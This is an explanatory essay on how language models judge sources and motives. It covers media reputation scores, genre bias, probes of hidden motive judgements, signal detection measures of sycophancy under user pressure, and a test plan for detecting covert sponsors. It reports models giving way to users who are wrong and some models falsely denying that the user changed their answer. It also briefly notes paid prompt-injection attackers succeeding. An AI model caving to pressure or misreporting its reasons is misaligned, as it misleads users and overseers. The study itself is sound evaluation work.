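Reputation scores are a convenient way to give a model evidence about a document's origin, but the scores can be biased. Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research*, examine how Media Bias/Fact Check calculates credibility. The site's reports supply the text for media background checks. An outlet earns up to four points for factual reporting, up to three for political balance, up to two for web traffic and one for having existed for ten years. It loses one point if its country has limited press freedom and two if the site rates the country as totally oppressive. An outlet needs six points to be rated highly credible.

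An outlet with a high rating for factual reporting (3 points), a slight political leaning (2) and medium traffic (1) earns six points and counts as highly credible. If it published the same articles from a country with limited press freedom, it would earn five points and fall to medium credibility.

A country's press freedom is some evidence of how reliable its newspapers are, since governments that control the press can make it print falsehoods. But the rubric deducts the same points from an independent paper whose reporters the state is prosecuting as from a state broadcaster. The points for traffic also favour large outlets over small ones, regardless of quality.

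Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues go further, arguing that the ratings are one person's opinions passed off as data and that they reflect the outlook of a ruling class. That political argument is harder to test than the arithmetic. The site warns that its ratings are "not a tested scientific method", but the researchers say users of the data often overlook this.

Media background checks use Media Bias/Fact Check's prose without its scores, but the prose may still reflect the judgements behind those scores. The problem is more direct when researchers use the scores to grade models. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared three models' ratings of news outlets with those of Media Bias/Fact Check and NewsGuard. A model that matched Media Bias/Fact Check perfectly would also have learned to mark outlets down for their country. The MALINT labels reflect a similar regional outlook.

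Models may add their own bias. *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (2025) reports that models rate press freedom lower than an established international index does. An assistant with that tendency could discount a country's newspapers twice, once because of the press freedom rating it retrieves and again because of its own low estimate.

Models can be biased by a story's genre as well as by politics or geography. A model that distrusts entertainment news could reject accurate reports, such as the celebrity site TMZ's 2009 report of Michael Jackson's death, which came nearly an hour before the television networks confirmed it. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested for this bias by giving four models true articles and asking whether each was real or fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly called entertainment stories fake 10.1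 percentage points more often than hard news, and GPT-5.2 did so 8.8 points more often. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable difference.

To test whether the breathless style of celebrity news explained the errors, Lai rewrote the entertainment stories in the style of hard news, but the models' verdicts changed little and not consistently. In a sample of the errors, the models treated claims about private life as impossible to verify or dismissed the genre itself. Prompting DeepSeek to act as a fact-checker of entertainment news halved its false alarms without any detectable loss in the fake stories it caught, but the same prompt did little for GPT-5.2.

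### Misread motives

A model can also correctly identify who wrote a text and still misjudge why. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) used a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, the authorities or the press. Five models and 867 people in two groups rated the doctor's possible motives on a six-point scale.

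| Motive | Models' average compared with people's |
|---|---|
| Helping others | +1.13 |
| Duty | +0.70 |
| Self-interest | −0.91 |
| Harming the colleague | −1.07 |

The models and the people broadly agreed about which choices showed good character, so a test of that judgment alone would have missed the difference in the motives they inferred. One of the human groups judged a doctor who reported the fraud to be no more motivated to help than one who kept quiet, but more hostile. Every model judged the doctor who reported it to be more motivated to help.

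In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) investigated whether a model represents the darker motives internally but omits them from its answer. They trained *probes*, simple statistical detectors that read a model's internal activity, on short texts that stated why somebody did something. They then applied the probes to Gemma 4 12B, an open-weight model, just before it gave its rating. In both readings, 1 matches a text that states the motive outright and 0 matches one that states its opposite.

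For self-interest and malice, the internal reading and the rating were both low and did not differ significantly, so the low ratings apparently did not mask a suspicion. For the kinder motives, the rating was higher than the reading. When the doctor reported the fraud internally, concern for others had a reading of 0.05 and a rating of 0.79, and duty had a reading of 0.69 and a rating of 1.18. Four recent Claude models gave a similar pattern of ratings, but the researchers could not take internal readings from them.

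The most useful result for judging documents comes from a parallel story about an insurance employee. When people explained in their own words why the employee acted, 8.5–16.3% mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues. Gemma did so in at most 1% of its answers. Adding a sentence that gave the employee a grudge raised Gemma's figure to 55–93%, so the model could reason about malice but hardly ever mentioned it unprompted.

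A covertly sponsored page lacks that sentence. The paid supplement ranking gives no reason to suspect the blogger, so a model with Gemma's habit would probably assume the blogger wants to help tired people. Nobody has tested this, and the parallel might not hold. Whistleblowing is widely admired, whereas models are trained on many warnings about advertisers. The models also judged a character in a story, not an author who was trying to persuade them.

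The doctor is invented and has no real motive, so people's ratings are not the truth either. People may be too cynical about whistleblowers. Gemma rated a doctor who kept quiet as less dutiful and less caring than people did, so its ratings were not always more favorable than theirs.

Wu and Dreher gave each model 200 invented personas for every version of the story, but the personas' age and student status hardly affected the answers. The results are therefore closer to asking one respondent many times than to surveying 200 different people.

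### Charity or suspicion

Studies of lie detection disagree about whether models lean towards believing or disbelieving what they read. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, by Markowitz and Hancock, found that people judged 59–64% of messages to be true, while the models of the time judged 67–99% to be true. GPT-4 did not suspect deception unless the question mentioned it. *Reasoning Isn’t Enough* (2025) found that reasoning models were less likely than other models to judge statements true, but still more likely than people. Several advanced models, including o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1, were good at recognising true statements but poor at recognising lies.

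Twelve later experiments, in which over 19,000 AI personas judged whether people were telling the truth, found the opposite (Michigan State University, 2025). According to Ground News' *How AI Personas Could Be Used to Detect Human Deception* (2025), the AI judged 85.8% of lies correctly but only 19.5% of truths.

A single model can accept deceptive texts and also reject honest ones. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that Mistral rarely considered whether a writer meant to deceive, and mostly judged whether the statement was factually plausible. It often missed lies that had an honest tone and a consistent story, and it often labeled true statements as lies because it judged them factually or scientifically wrong. A model with these biases would tend to accept a calm paid review and reject an accurate report of a surprising discovery.

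Given these results, "charitable" and "suspicious" are poor descriptions of a model as a whole. These labels describe how readily a model accepts claims in a particular task, not how accurately it distinguishes credible claims from others.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

*Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, measures the two separately. *Sensitivity* is the ability to tell good input from bad, which d′ measures as z(H) − z(F). H is the share of good input that a model accepts, and F is the share of bad input that it accepts. The *criterion* is the overall readiness to accept, and it uses the same two shares, again converted into standard deviations by z:

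c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

A negative c means that the model accepts readily, and a positive c means that it is reluctant.

The lie-detection figures show why both numbers are necessary. The judge correctly identified 85.8% of lies, but it did so by disbelieving most statements, whether true or false. It believed 19.5% of truths and 14.2% of lies, which gives a d′ of about 0.2 and a c of about 1.0, so it could barely tell the two apart.

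Basta and colleagues' study of user pressure measures both quantities in the same models. In the table for Ministral 3 14B, F, which stands for manipulation, is the share of conversations in which the model gave way to a user who was wrong. H is the share in which it gave way to a user who was right.

| What the user did | F | H | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the model to double-check its answer | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
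| Disagreed in increasingly strong words | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.89 | −0.51 |
| Repeated the same answer up to five times | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.87 | −0.93 |

When the user persisted, Ministral accepted six times as much manipulation and more than twice as many valid corrections as it did after a neutral request, but its sensitivity hardly changed. The neutral request exaggerates the contrast with the other rows because it named no alternative, so the model could only reach the user's answer by itself. But the user names an answer in both the second and third rows, and they show the same pattern.

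The model had become more likely to agree with everyone. Seeing this requires both columns, because the first alone would suggest that pressure had destroyed the model's judgement, and the second alone would suggest that pressure had made it better at learning from mistakes.

Attempts to fix the problem can also make a model reject valid corrections. Basta and colleagues told GPT-6 Luna to treat insistence or claimed expertise as a reason to recheck its answer, and to change it only if an argument or a fact held up. When users claimed expertise, its acceptance of wrong answers fell from 6.7% to 0.7%, but its acceptance of right ones fell from 60.8% to 31.9%. The criterion, which measures reluctance to accept any answer, rose from 0.60 to 1.40. The rise in d′, which measures the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was small and well within the margin of error.

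The instruction improved discrimination in Llama 3.3 70B, most clearly when users cited a source. But without the instruction, that model gave way in nearly every conversation, so it had a lot of room to improve.

A prompt that tells an assistant to watch for hidden motives may likewise only lower its threshold for suspicion, without improving its ability to tell which documents have such motives. The F1 scores for intent-based inoculation cannot rule this out.

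### When hidden sponsors are rare

Raising the criterion is not always a mistake, because the best setting depends on how common bad input is and on what each kind of error costs. If a share *p* of documents have a hidden sponsor, a detector should flag one only when

P(evidence | sponsored) / P(evidence | not sponsored) > (1 − p)/p · (cost of a wrong flag / cost of a miss)

If 2% of documents are covertly sponsored and a missed sponsorship is as bad as a wrong flag, flagging a document is justified only when the evidence is more than 49 times as likely with sponsorship as without it. If a miss is ten times as bad as a wrong flag, the threshold drops to 4.9 times.

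Suppose an assistant reads 10,000 documents, of which 2% are covertly sponsored. Its detector catches 80% of the sponsored documents and wrongly flags 10% of the others. That is a d′ of 2.1, higher than any model scored in the user-pressure study. The detector flags 160 of the 200 sponsored documents and 980 of the 9,800 others, so only 14% of its flags are right.

| Detector | Share sponsored | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
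|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 2% | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| The same detector, with a stricter threshold | 2% | 84 | 98 | 46% |
| A better detector: catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 2% | 160 | 98 | 62% |
| The first detector, on shopping pages | 30% | 2,400 | 700 | 77% |

The stricter threshold removes most of the wrong flags but misses 116 of the 200 sponsored documents. Only better sensitivity reduces wrong flags without losing correct ones. The last row uses an invented sponsorship rate of 30% for shopping pages, at which the unimproved detector is right about three times out of four. The same detector would look even better on a benchmark where half of the documents are sponsored.

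Overall accuracy doesn't help either. The first detector classifies 89.8% of the 10,000 documents correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would score 98%.

An assistant that discarded every flagged document would lose 980 honest ones, along with whatever was accurate in the 160 sponsored ones. With flags this unreliable, a better response is a quick second check, such as looking for the site's disclosures or an independent source for the same claim. The check has to use different evidence, because the same model would probably repeat its mistakes if asked again about the same text.

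### A test plan

A good test should separate the effect of a page's sponsor from the effect of whether its claim is true. Researchers could start with pages that make a checkable claim, for example that a supplement contains 14 mg of iron per capsule. Each page would have four versions, with the claim either true or false and the sponsor either an independent tester or the seller. Half of the trials would also include a laboratory result that confirms or refutes the claim.

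| | Independent tester's page | Seller's page |
|---|---|---|
| No laboratory result | Report the claim with moderate confidence | Report it as the seller's claim, with less confidence |
| Laboratory result also retrieved | Follow the laboratory | Follow the laboratory |

Without the laboratory result, a model cannot tell true pages from false ones, so the sponsor should affect only the model's criterion. With the result, the model's sensitivity should be high for both sponsors, and the gap between them should almost disappear. A model that still rejects the seller's true claim after the laboratory has confirmed it is showing false suspicion.

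Researchers should also swap details that reveal nothing about an author's interests, such as a nationality or a filename, and check that the answers stay the same. They should report the size of the change for each document before averaging, because opposite changes can easily cancel out, as Popov's results show. When sponsors are governments, researchers should swap them in both directions, testing the model on the same claim attributed to Moscow and to Kyiv.

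Users can try a rough version of the sponsor swap themselves. A press release on the German science news service idw about Germani and Spitale's study recommends asking the same question with and without the source. It also suggests having the model score a text on its evidence, logic, clarity and treatment of counter-arguments. Scoring keeps attention on the content, but a paid ranking can be clear and logical, so users still need the answer that takes the source into account.

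The test should use the same retrieved documents, translated into several languages. In the audit of Latvia's election, the language of the question changed which sources the assistants cited, so nobody could tell whether the models also read those sources less critically in Russian. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* found that models miss lies for similar reasons in German and English, but those languages are closely related, so the result is weak evidence about others.

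Each question also needs to be asked more than once, because a model's answers can vary. Mistral gave four kinds of answer to one question about a Ukrainian village. But adding documents usually helps more than adding repeats. Popov collected 152 ratings for each of 4 texts in the first study, then 12 ratings for each of 90 texts, because the models were fairly consistent on any one text and the label effects differed between texts.

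Sponsors will adapt to whatever the assistant has learned, so the test needs writers who adapt too. Researchers could pay them to revise the seller's pages until the assistant stops discounting those pages, without changing the sponsor or the claim. The writers might remove exclamation marks, imitate a medical review, or pick a name that resembles a trusted outlet's. GPT-5 Mini scored perfectly on a fixed set of injection attacks, but paid attackers later succeeded against it, which is a good reason to report results both before and after such revisions.

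The last check is whether the reason an assistant gives is the one that led to its answer. Asking the assistant is not enough. Basta and colleagues asked models that had yielded to a user whether the user's message had changed their answer. Ministral 3 8B denied this influence 30.5% of the time after giving up a correct answer because of an appeal to the user's word, while most other models did so less than 10% of the time. These figures are rough, because human coders agreed only moderately on what counted as a denial and some models misunderstood the question.

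Changing the stated reason and running the question again is more informative. If an assistant writes that it discounted a review because of a commission, researchers can delete the mention of the commission from the page. If the assistant still discounts the review across many repeats, the commission did not cause it. An assistant might also write that it rejected a review because it cites no trials, but accept the same review when researchers change the author's nationality. In that case, the missing trials cannot be the whole explanation.

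Probes like Wu and Shi's offer another check on open-weight models, since they can reveal when a motive in the stated answer is nearly absent from the model's internal activity. Because a probe can also detect information that the model never uses, Wu and Shi altered the internal activity directly, and Gemma's ratings of malice and self-interest rose to the human level.
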